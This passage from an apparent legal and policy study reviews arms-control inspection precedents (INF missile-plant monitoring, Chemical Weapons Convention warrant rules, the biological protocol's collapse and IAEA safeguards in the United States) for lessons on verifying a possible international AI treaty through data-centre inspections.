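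In exchange, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment each time it entered the country. Escorts checked it in front of the inspectors until both sides were satisfied that it could do nothing unconnected with the inspection. If an item failed, the host impounded it until the inspectors left the country. Equipment stored at the airport stayed in tamper-proof containers, and nobody could access it unless both sides were present.

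The treaty also barred inspectors from entering the plant and limited what they could examine outside it. They could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant, but they could look inside only if it was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. If the host declared that a canister contained a missile, inspectors could weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents from outside. They could have up to eight of these canisters opened each year.

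At Magna the Soviet team used a tape measure and a fixed rod to look for cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of a Pershing II's first stage. It chose not to install an imaging system. At Votkinsk the Americans had closed-circuit television, infrared devices that traced the outline of passing traffic, and an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which could measure a missile's second stage inside its railcar. Hughes Technical Services, a private company, provided up to 23 of the 30 inspectors there. Its employees, who included technicians, linguists and chefs, had the same treaty status as the military officers in charge.

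The Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva, handled practical questions. In December 1989 its work produced a long memorandum of agreement that revised equipment and procedures at both plants. One change cut the length that triggered an inspection at Magna from 3.68 to 3.25 metres, according to a footnote in Harahan's history at the Federation of American Scientists. Under the protocol, such changes did not count as amendments to the treaty, so they did not have to go back to the Senate.

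The law professors Goldsmith and Rabkin objected to a similar power in New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, because it would let the American and Russian executive branches change US obligations without the Senate's consent. AI monitoring equipment would need to be revised much more often than a measuring rod, so negotiators would want a commission with this power, and some senators would probably resist it.

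### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

CargoScan needed Soviet approval at several stages. A Soviet delegation examined a full-scale model of the proposed equipment in New Mexico in April 1988, before the treaty entered into force. Soviet officials then had to approve the technical documents and, after American tests, the equipment and its operating procedures.

American experts declared the X-ray machine ready in early 1990. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the machine's data on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that they wanted to ensure the X-ray recorded only the missile's dimensions. The American site commander, Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the December memorandum already authorised the system.

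When a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant on 1 March, Peterson asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days while their governments argued. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were taking it away. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had the team take photographs and used the separate right to have the canister opened. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

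The US secretary of state protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, who agreed after five days on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns. In Harahan's account at the Federation of American Scientists, these changes did not affect how well the machine worked, and it was scanning railcars by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015), one of the American inspectors, calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

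The protocol clearly gave the Americans the right to take images. It was less clear about who decided when a machine was ready for use, so the Soviet Union could delay the scans without disputing that right. No court or arbitrator could rule on the question. The Americans could still take manual measurements and look inside an open canister, which probably made it easier to wait for a settlement. A host state would have much the same worry about what else a network tap in an AI data centre records and where the data goes. It could raise that worry again with every software update.

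### Why the Constitution caused little trouble

The Soviet state owned Votkinsk, so no private owner could object. In the United States, the treaty mostly opened military bases. It exempted missile factories from the ordinary inspections, which left Magna as the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever watched continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Launcher factories were not exempt, and the treaty's data annex listed one run by Martin Marietta, another defence contractor.

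Even at Magna, the intrusion was small in Fourth Amendment terms. Inspectors stayed outside the fence and at most glanced at workers' ordinary cars, which were too small to hold a rocket stage. Searches of larger vehicles mainly affected Hercules, which was cooperating.

In *Arms Control Inspection*, a 1988 law review article, Koplow examined the inspection methods then under discussion and concluded that many were lawful in the United States, but that some would need a warrant and others would be unconstitutional in any form. He wanted negotiators to consider the Fourth Amendment before they agreed on procedures. By 1991, Carnahan reported in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* that commentators were raising such doubts increasingly often. Negotiations had by then moved on to chemical weapons, and inspectors would have to enter ordinary commercial plants.

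The experience at Magna is fairly weak evidence about inspecting a commercial data centre. A guard at the gate can spot a 3-metre rocket stage, and perhaps a lorry full of AI chips, but a training run produces nothing that could be measured there. Inspectors or their equipment would have to go inside to learn about the computation, and the Soviet Union never had that right at Hercules.

### START, New START and expiry

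The 13-year inspection period ended in 2001, and the Russian inspectors went home. Their data centre and booths ended up in storage at Wendover, Utah, with the original furniture and monitoring equipment still inside, according to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*. The treaty's other inspection rights had also expired by then, but the treaty remained in force until 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, citing Russian violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives the chronology.

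In 1991 the two countries extended inspection to their long-range weapons by signing the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, which kept American monitors at Votkinsk and let Moscow post its own at the Utah plant of another contractor, Thiokol. Inspectors could also look at the front end of a missile to check that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. A study for the Defense Nuclear Agency considered whether instruments could do this instead of inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees the step from intermediate-range to long-range missiles as part of a pattern in which every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI too, so that the legal powers and precedents exist if governments later want more. The pattern is real, but it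 comes from a handful of treaties, and the two superpowers began with missiles they had agreed to destroy.

START expired in December 2009, and the last American monitors left Votkinsk. The successor treaty, New START, had no resident inspectors but allowed up to 18 short-notice visits a year, mostly to bases for missiles, bombers and submarines. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, only seven more than the two-thirds minimum by Smith's count in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020).

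Visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Global Security Review. In late 2026 neither country has a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces, either through short-notice visits or by stationing inspectors at a factory gate. The remaining on-site inspections are multilateral. The main example is inspection by the international chemical weapons inspectorate, which can still send staff to both countries.

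## International inspectors at American chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Under it, international inspectors enter private American chemical plants and read their records, whereas the Soviet monitors at Magna never went inside the Hercules fence. The Convention's inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Convention is the fullest American precedent for letting foreign officials into ordinary businesses, largely because Congress had to decide what would happen when an owner refused an inspection.

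The Convention covers private companies because it bases a state's duties mainly on territory. Negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company it partly owns in another country, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a government commentary. They made each state responsible for everything relevant on its territory, whoever owned it, and for anything the state itself owned elsewhere. Under an AI agreement that followed this pattern, the United States would be responsible for a foreign company's chips in Texas, and Malaysia for an American company's chips in Johor.

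### Routine and challenge inspections

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Companies that handle more than set amounts must declare their plants. The Technical Secretariat then picks some of these plants for routine inspection to check whether the declarations are accurate. For many of the more sensitive plants, the US government and the OPCW have negotiated a facility agreement that settles in advance where inspectors may go.

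Any member state can accuse another of a breach and ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues' rule for AI inspections instead requires consensus for an inspection to go ahead.

The timetable is in an annex to the Convention, printed in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. At an undeclared site it runs as follows:

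- The OPCW tells the host state which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the team lands.
- Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 36 hours, the host brings the team to the edge of the site.
- If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they have another 72 hours to negotiate.
- The host must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after it landed.

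At most declared plants, the host has 24 hours to get the team to the perimeter, and inspectors enter after a briefing of up to three hours. No inspector may be a national of the accusing state or the host. A US–China agreement in which each country inspected the other would lack this protection.

A violator could clean up a lot in four and a half days, although chemical traces are hard to remove completely. An AI data centre operator could delete a banned model much faster, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues allow only 24 hours.

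Once inside, inspectors have to accept managed access. The host may remove papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. Most of these methods would work well in an AI data centre, except for logging off the computers, since inspectors would be there to check them.

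Paragraph 41 of the annex requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations it has on property rights or on searches and seizures. The host may also take measures necessary to protect national security, but it may not use the paragraph to conceal a violation. Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in some other way.

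American lawyers had worried about this during the negotiations. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, records that the US position at the time would have let a host refuse a challenge inspection of an undeclared site if the search conflicted with its legal obligations. The final text gives the host less latitude, because it must still offer other evidence if it refuses access.

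### When an inspection needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment restrains the US government, but it also covers OPCW inspections because American law authorizes the inspectors to enter private plants. Before a criminal search, police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. If a company freely consents to an inspection, that inspection raises no Fourth Amendment problem.

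Regulatory inspections fit this rule badly, because an inspector who checks every building in a district doesn't suspect any particular occupant. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the city needed one, but made it easier to get by allowing a judge to issue it if the city had reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. This kind of warrant is called an administrative warrant. In See v. City of Seattle, decided the same day, the Court extended the warrant requirement to a locked commercial warehouse.

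When Congress created a federal inspectorate for workplace safety, it authorised inspectors to enter practically any workplace without a warrant. The owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned an inspector away, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978). The government could still inspect without suspecting a violation, but an owner who objected could insist on a warrant showing that officials had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

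The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, reasoning that anyone who enters such a business expects government inspections. In New York v. Burger (1987), it upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn car junkyard. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest, and the statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. To meet the last condition, a statute must give owners notice that inspections will happen and limit the inspections' time, place and scope.

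City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and hoteliers who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The majority also held that hotels were not closely regulated. It said the Court had only ever put four industries in that class: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Chemicals were not on the list, and AI data centres seem unlikely to join it soon, given how little specific regulation they have had.

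### The Justice Department's opinion

The Clinton administration had to explain how the Convention could fit with this law, and Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel did so before a Senate subcommittee in September 1996. The department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) records his explanation.

Shiffrin expected most owners to consent, partly because the chemical industry supported the Convention. If an owner refused a routine inspection, the government would ask for an administrative warrant, which he argued it would get easily. Four major environmental statutes already regulated chemical makers, so their expectation of privacy was low, and a company that had declared its plant knew inspectors might come. The OPCW would also choose plants by neutral criteria, as Camara required.

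In his analysis, the type of warrant needed for a challenge inspection depended on the site. At a declared plant, an administrative warrant would again be enough. An undeclared site would probably lie outside the regulated chemical industry, so the government might be unable to get an administrative warrant. It might then need a criminal warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone there had violated the Convention or the American statute.

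Shiffrin accepted that the evidence would sometimes fall short. In that case the inspection could not go forward. He argued that the United States would still comply fully with the Convention, because paragraph 41 lets a host take its constitution into account.

This is a good answer to the objection that the United States cannot obey both the Convention and its own constitution. It slightly overstates the claim of full compliance, because if a search were blocked, the government would still have a duty under paragraph 42 to offer other evidence. That evidence could include air and soil samples, which inspectors may take in a 50-metre band around the site, and perhaps aerial photographs. In Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical complex from the air without a warrant.

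Patel has since weakened one part of Shiffrin's reasoning. The environmental statutes he relied on cover many kinds of business, and the Patel majority found that kind of general regulation insufficient to make hotels closely regulated. His conclusion still holds because the government would get a warrant anyway.

### The Senate's conditions and the 1998 act

The Senate consented to the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (U.S. Senate, 1997). One provided that the Convention did not require or authorise anything that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Another required a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection without the owner's consent, even at declared plants, where the Justice Department had thought an administrative warrant was enough. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons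 Convention* credits this language to a compromise with two Republican senators, Trent Lott and Jesse Helms. Clinton (1997) certified on 25 April, in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, that the government would follow the warrant rules.

The senators also tried to protect trade secrets. If an OPCW employee leaked a company's confidential information and the company lost money, the President would have to tell Congress. The OPCW would then have 270 days to waive the employee's immunity so that an American court could hear a claim. If it did not, and the company had no other satisfactory settlement, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution. The condition gives the OPCW a strong reason to cooperate but does not compensate the company.

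Congress passed the implementing legislation in October 1998, about 18 months after the Convention took effect. The legislation's inspection rules, which cover each visit from the first notice through sampling, are in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title.

**Notice and escorts.** For a routine inspection, the government must give the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible afterward. In the notice, the government names the inspectors and explains how the OPCW chose the site. For a challenge inspection, officials decide when to give notice, but they must include the accusing state's evidence or reasons. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, except at sites where the United States is destroying its own chemical weapons. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them, which reassures owners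 that the visit will not become a pollution inspection. The President can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the objection.

The government must first ask the owner or operator for consent. Either may refuse "for any reason or no reason". A separate section makes it unlawful to block an inspection that the act authorises. The two provisions are consistent if refusing consent is lawful but resisting a warrant is not.

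If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the owner present. The government must swear that the Convention is in force for the United States, that the plant has to report data and is open to routine inspection, and that the inspection has a purpose the act permits. It must also list the areas, items and documents to be searched, give the start and end times, and show that the visit will stay within the Convention's limits on length. Except at Schedule 1 sites, a plant site can receive no more than two routine inspections in a calendar year. Plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals or certain unlisted organic chemicals also share a national limit of 20.

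The government must show how the OPCW chose the plant. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the OPCW must choose at random, typically by computer, with weights for geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. If the sworn statement covers all this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The judge checks whether officials followed the rules, not whether the company has done anything wrong. An AI agreement could copy this fairly directly by choosing data centres at random from a register of chips.

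The U.S. Code sets a much stricter standard for a challenge inspection that an owner refuses, requiring the government to get a criminal warrant. The government has to show a judge probable cause, describe the place and the things to be searched, and hand over the accusing state's evidence along with any of its own. Federal lawyers would therefore have to persuade an American judge that a foreign government's suspicion of an American company was well founded. They would probably fail if the suspicion rested on intelligence that the foreign government would not share.

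**Limits on what inspectors see.** An inspection can cover anything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records and vehicles. Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, sales, personnel, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it. Excluding research data would be awkward in an AI agreement aimed at research, because the exclusion would cover most of what inspectors needed to read.

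Inspectors can obtain samples, but the owner or operator decides who takes them. No sample may leave the United States for analysis, although the Chemical Weapons Convention allows analysis at approved laboratories abroad. A state that accuses the United States of a violation might therefore have to trust an American laboratory's analysis of the samples. A similar ban on exporting data would prevent inspectors from checking American AI training records at a neutral data centre abroad.

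**The President's refusal.** The President may deny any request for an inspection that may threaten national security. The U.S. Code adds that this power must be used consistently with eliminating chemical weapons, but it provides no procedure for testing the President's judgment. Paragraph 41 of the annex lets a host protect national security by managing access, which is a good deal narrower than turning inspectors away. A President who used the full power would be acting lawfully at home and quite possibly breaching the Convention. Other countries could also copy the exception. (Nuclear agreements handle this differently, with exclusions that the other side has accepted in the text.)

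### The Fourth Amendment critics

Most of the published criticism dates from before the 1998 act, and some of it attacks bills that Congress later changed. Rotunda, a constitutional scholar at the University of Illinois, made the broadest case in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998). He argued that if workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant in Barlow's, chemical-weapons inspectors needed one even more, because their searches were more intrusive and could extend to private homes.

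Rotunda also argued that the exception for closely regulated industries could not justify the Convention's inspections. The Supreme Court had allowed warrantless inspections of mines in Donovan v. Dewey (1981), but the mining statute covered every mine, fixed how often inspectors would come and published the standards they would apply. If a mine operator refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the operator could object. The Convention had none of these features. The Court had also recognised in the Dow Chemical case that the company had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its buildings.

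Rotunda's most unusual argument was that loopholes make the Convention's inspections legally vulnerable, because a search that catches few violators is harder to call reasonable. In Chandler v. Miller (1997), the Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for candidates for office, partly because a candidate could easily evade them by abstaining for a few weeks. Rotunda thought the Convention had the same defect, because its inspectors can examine lorries leaving a suspected site but not private cars, and a car boot could hold enough of a chemical weapon to kill many people. The argument is strongest against searches without a warrant, such as the Georgia tests. It could still be used against an AI scheme that monitored large data centres closely if anyone could avoid it by using several small ones.

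Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute objected to the exception itself, which he called "pernicious to the core". He read the Fourth Amendment as protecting people from searches that particular facts do not justify, so even regular, well-announced searches would need evidence. He thought the Convention would be useless if it required proper warrants and would strip Americans of their rights if it did not.

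On the other side of the argument, a study by Stockton, Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman proposed a statute making the handling of Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals a closely regulated industry, so that routine inspections would need no warrant. It recommended that challenge inspections of declared plants also need no warrant, because a judge who refused one could put the United States in breach of the treaty. It also recommended banning injunctions against inspections and letting owners sue for damages afterwards.

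Pilon replied that paying compensation does not cure a Fourth Amendment violation, just as it would not cure the government's silencing of a speaker. In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, Hersey and Ventura (1998) argued that a 1997 bill's ban on injunctions was unconstitutional because it removed the one remedy that could stop an unlawful search before it happened. The act's sections on warrants and refusals contain no such ban.

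Congress gave the critics most of what they had asked for when it required warrants. Rotunda had urged it to authorise no search without one. The remaining objection to routine inspections, which would be Pilon's, is that an administrative warrant requires no evidence of wrongdoing, but Camara established that rule in 1967 and it is settled law.

Challenge inspections are harder to defend as a practical tool. Hersey and Ventura argued that officials would probably be unable to meet the constitutional standard for a warrant, and the 1998 act kept that standard. If the accusing state has only a suspicion, an unwilling American owner can probably keep the inspectors out, and if it has strong evidence, it needs a search less. Pilon's dilemma is therefore about right for an undeclared private site. It is much weaker for government sites, where a state weapons programme is more likely to be, because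 the government has no Fourth Amendment rights against itself.

Government contractors fall in between. Stockton thought the government could require contractors to waive their rights as a condition of the contract, provided the waiver was rationally related to the government's interest. Rotunda disagreed, citing South Dakota v. Dole (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld a condition on highway money for the states but warned that Congress could not use its spending to induce unconstitutional acts. Rotunda reads a lot into Dole, which did not concern a company waiving its own rights. But the worry about forced waivers has some force if the government is a company's only large customer.

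Critics and officials also disagreed about paragraph 41. Rotunda correctly pointed out that it covers only challenge inspections, and that the host government can invoke it but a private owner cannot. If a court blocked a routine inspection, the United States would have no equivalent clause to rely on. Nor could it have added one when it joined, because the Convention forbids reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with its purpose. Inspectors also cannot tell whether a constitutional objection is sincere without seeing what they have been refused access to. This problem applies to any constitutional exception in an inspection agreement, which is why the duty to provide other evidence matters so much.

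### Do inspectors need an American appointment?

John Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, raised a different objection, based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, in Senate testimony that appears in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). The clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States", with the Senate's consent for the most senior ones. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is such an officer.

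Yoo argued that the Technical Secretariat exercised authority of this kind when it decided which American sites to search, and that its inspectors did so when they carried out the searches. Only federal law gave either of them the right to enter private property. Yet no American official had appointed them or could dismiss them, so voters could not hold anyone responsible if they abused the power. Earlier decisions had treated tax inspectors and army chaplains as officers, and Yoo thought that a person who could search a factory had at least as much authority as a chaplain.

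He criticized a 1996 bill that made warrants optional, and he suggested several changes. American officials could conduct the searches while the international inspectors watched and advised. A federal judge could approve each search, provided the judge was free to refuse. For searches without a warrant, an American official could review each request under criteria set by Congress. Alternatively, the government could appoint the inspectors as American officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens.

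The last solution, appointing the inspectors as American officers, would be difficult under a US–China agreement. The Constitution forbids American officers to hold an office under a foreign state without the consent of Congress. Yoo doubted that the OPCW counts as a foreign state, but China is one, so Congress would have to consent to Chinese officials serving both governments.

Pilon endorsed Yoo's argument and also argued that Congress could not hand its authority to foreign officials, even if voters could hold them accountable, because the people had never given Congress the power to do so.

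Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, international inspectors need no government power to enter a plant if its owner consents. If the owner refuses, an American judge must approve the search. A 1999 executive order authorises the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and execute certain warrants, so an American official can be in charge of a compelled inspection. The inspectors report what they find but cannot punish anyone, and only American prosecutors can bring charges.

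Later case law probably helps the government too. In Lucia v. SEC (2018), the Supreme Court described an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. An OPCW inspector who spends a few days at an American plant holds no continuing American position. A Chinese official posted permanently at a data centre, with a right under American law to approve or stop training runs, would look more like an officer. Yoo's objection would therefore be stronger against Scher and colleagues' draft than against the Convention.

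### A power that no state has used

US courts do not appear to have ruled on whether the inspection scheme is constitutional. The Supreme Court considered the criminal provisions of the chemical weapons act in Bond v. United States (2014). Prosecutors had used the act to charge a Pennsylvania woman who spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Court held that Congress had not meant the act to reach such a local crime, so it did not need to decide how far the treaty power extends. The lack of rulings on inspections is some evidence that relying on owners' consent usually works, but it leaves no precedent for an owner who refuses and goes to court.

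The warrant rule for challenge inspections has not been tested either, because no state requested one in the Convention's first 24 years, and there is no public record of a request since. The senators who attached the conditions had expected such requests. One condition requires the President to urgently seek a challenge inspection if there is persuasive evidence that another member's violation threatens American security.

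Syria was an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. A week after a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Inspectors could have searched the bombed sites, at least in principle. The Syrian government had hidden weapons from the OPCW. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of concealed chemical munitions in May 2026, more than a year after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, according to the Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

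States have several reasons not to request a search. A search that finds nothing may clear a guilty government, the accusation can reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused may request a search in return. States tend to use other channels, even for serious charges. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. It asked for the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, and for Sudan to investigate the allegations against it.

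The power to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, since a cheating state can't be sure that nobody will use it. But an AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections to find secret data centres would be relying on a method that has never been used in practice.

Funding has been a more immediate problem than warrants. The Homeland Security News Wire reported that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that late payments, particularly by the United States, might force the organization to cut core activities. A host state can therefore weaken an inspectorate by paying late, even if it allows every inspection.

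### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept short visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001, when the text was nearly complete, the United States rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed.

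A Cato Institute briefing raised the by then familiar constitutional objections, arguing that the protocol would threaten privacy under the Fourth Amendment, the separation of powers under the Appointments Clause and intellectual property under the Fifth Amendment. But the 1998 act had shown that Congress could deal with most of these problems by requiring warrants and American escorts.

The Bush administration relied mainly on other grounds. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the protocol would do little to catch violators and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The previous Democratic administration, under Bill Clinton, had similar doubts about effectiveness. The briefing noted that it had supported the talks but conceded that it did not consider the biological convention verifiable.

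American chemical manufacturers had supported the chemical convention, despite warning that the loss of a trade secret could cost millions of dollars. Drug companies were much more hostile to routine visits under the biological protocol, with good reason. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a living strain that it spent years developing, and if an inspector takes a few cells, a competitor can grow more. Chemical inspectors can test a sample only for listed substances and learn little about the rest of the process, but limiting the tests does not protect a strain once someone has stolen it. An AI model's weights are similar, because one copy is enough to run the model anywhere with suitable chips.

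## Nuclear safeguards in the United States

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons. Its other members must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which include accounting for nuclear material, inspections, cameras and seals. The United States has no such duty, but it has let the IAEA into its nuclear plants, including some owned by private companies.

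The United States accepted inspections mainly for commercial reasons. Countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would cost them money and expose trade secrets while their American competitors escaped both. In December 1967, with the treaty talks stalled over this, President Lyndon Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance". Colin Powell, then secretary of state, called the offer critical to winning over Germany and Japan in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell 2002). He was seeking approval for a further agreement, so he had some reason to play up the success of the first.

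### A list that the host writes

The promise became a treaty, usually called the voluntary offer, which took effect in December 1980 with the Senate's consent. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States "undertakes to permit" safeguards, which is close to the wording on which Medellín lost. This has mattered little for commercial nuclear plants because they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and federal regulations require licence holders to comply with the agreement, according to the NRC guide *IAEA Safeguards*. American AI data centres operate without a comparable licence, so an inspection agreement would need some other way to bind them.

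The United States voluntarily decides which sites to list as eligible for IAEA inspection. When a company applies to build a nuclear plant, the NRC nominates the plant for the list, and federal agencies check whether it has any link to activities of direct national-security significance. If it has none, the State Department sends the revised list to Congress for a 60-day review and then to the IAEA, which chooses the sites to inspect.

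Once the IAEA has picked a plant, its rights are fairly strong. It can make routine inspections with a day's or a week's notice, depending on the material, and some with no notice. The United States may reject an inspector, but the IAEA's board can take up repeated refusals. Either side can take most disputes to a tribunal whose decisions are binding, an option that neither superpower had at Votkinsk. Turning inspectors away from a selected plant could breach the agreement. However, the United States can remove the plant from the list at any time without breaching the agreement, and in exceptional circumstances it can do so without advance notice. Safeguards at the plant then end.

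On routine visits, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors may go only to agreed points and read only specified records. If a step in the process is commercially sensitive, the United States can ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around it and account for the material that crosses the boundary. An AI agreement could treat a hall of servers similarly, by counting chips and metering power from outside.

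### Three hundred eligible sites, one inspected

White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, count about 300 facilities on the list in 2017, most of them with NRC licences and 29 under the Department of Energy. The IAEA had inspected about 20. They estimate that there were 700 to 1,000 inspections since 1981. The first 209, up to 1990, took place at 14 sites, including six nuclear power stations and six fuel factories.

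From 1994 the IAEA mostly visited stores of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the United States no longer needed for weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) records that the United States had requested every inspection since 1993, to document what happened to this surplus. The IAEA later inspected a commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico, once in 2014 and once in 2015.

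By December 2020 the IAEA was inspecting only one American site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to the NRC. The New Mexico plant and three fuel factories were only sending it accounts of their nuclear material.

The low number seems to result more from the IAEA's limited budget than from American resistance. The IAEA already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, so it would learn little by looking for them. The Bush administration told the Senate committee that it did not expect the IAEA to "waste scarce resources" in a nuclear-weapon state. As with chemical plants, there is therefore little evidence of what happens when a private owner objects.

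### The Additional Protocol and its exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), IAEA inspectors had missed almost all of it during their annual inspections of declared sites, although some of the work took place near buildings they visited. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to make such secret work easier to detect.

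A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also grant "complementary access" by letting inspectors into places outside the ordinary safeguards routine, some of them undeclared. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, but this can be two hours or less if inspectors are already at a site and want to see another part of it.

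The United States signed its own version of the Additional Protocol in June 1998. It contains the whole model text and adds two US rights. Article 1.b, the national-security exclusion, lets the United States exclude any application of the protocol that it decides would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national-security significance, or to related places or information. Article 1.c lets the United States instead admit inspectors and use managed access to protect them. The permitted managed-access measures are much the same as those at chemical plants.

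The department responsible for an activity decides whether to invoke the exclusion, and usually does so by leaving a site out of the American declaration so that inspectors don't ask to see it. If the IAEA asks to visit an undeclared place, the United States can refuse on the same ground. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the government could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation". The IAEA would have no right to challenge the decision.

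In April 2002 the American ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, wrote to its director general that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of these rights. The IAEA did not reply, and committee staff who asked about the letter in Vienna found no sign of a negative reaction. Brooks assured the senators that this was a national-security exemption and not "a national inconvenience exemption", but nobody outside the US government can check whether a given use of it is for security or convenience.

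The committee approved the protocol 19 to 0. It made Brill's letter part of the basis for the Senate's consent and required the President to certify that officials would assess the security risks at sensitive sites before inspections could begin. The Senate consented in 2004, but the protocol did not take effect until January 2009, partly because Congress had to pass a statute and agencies had to write regulations.

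### The 2006 act

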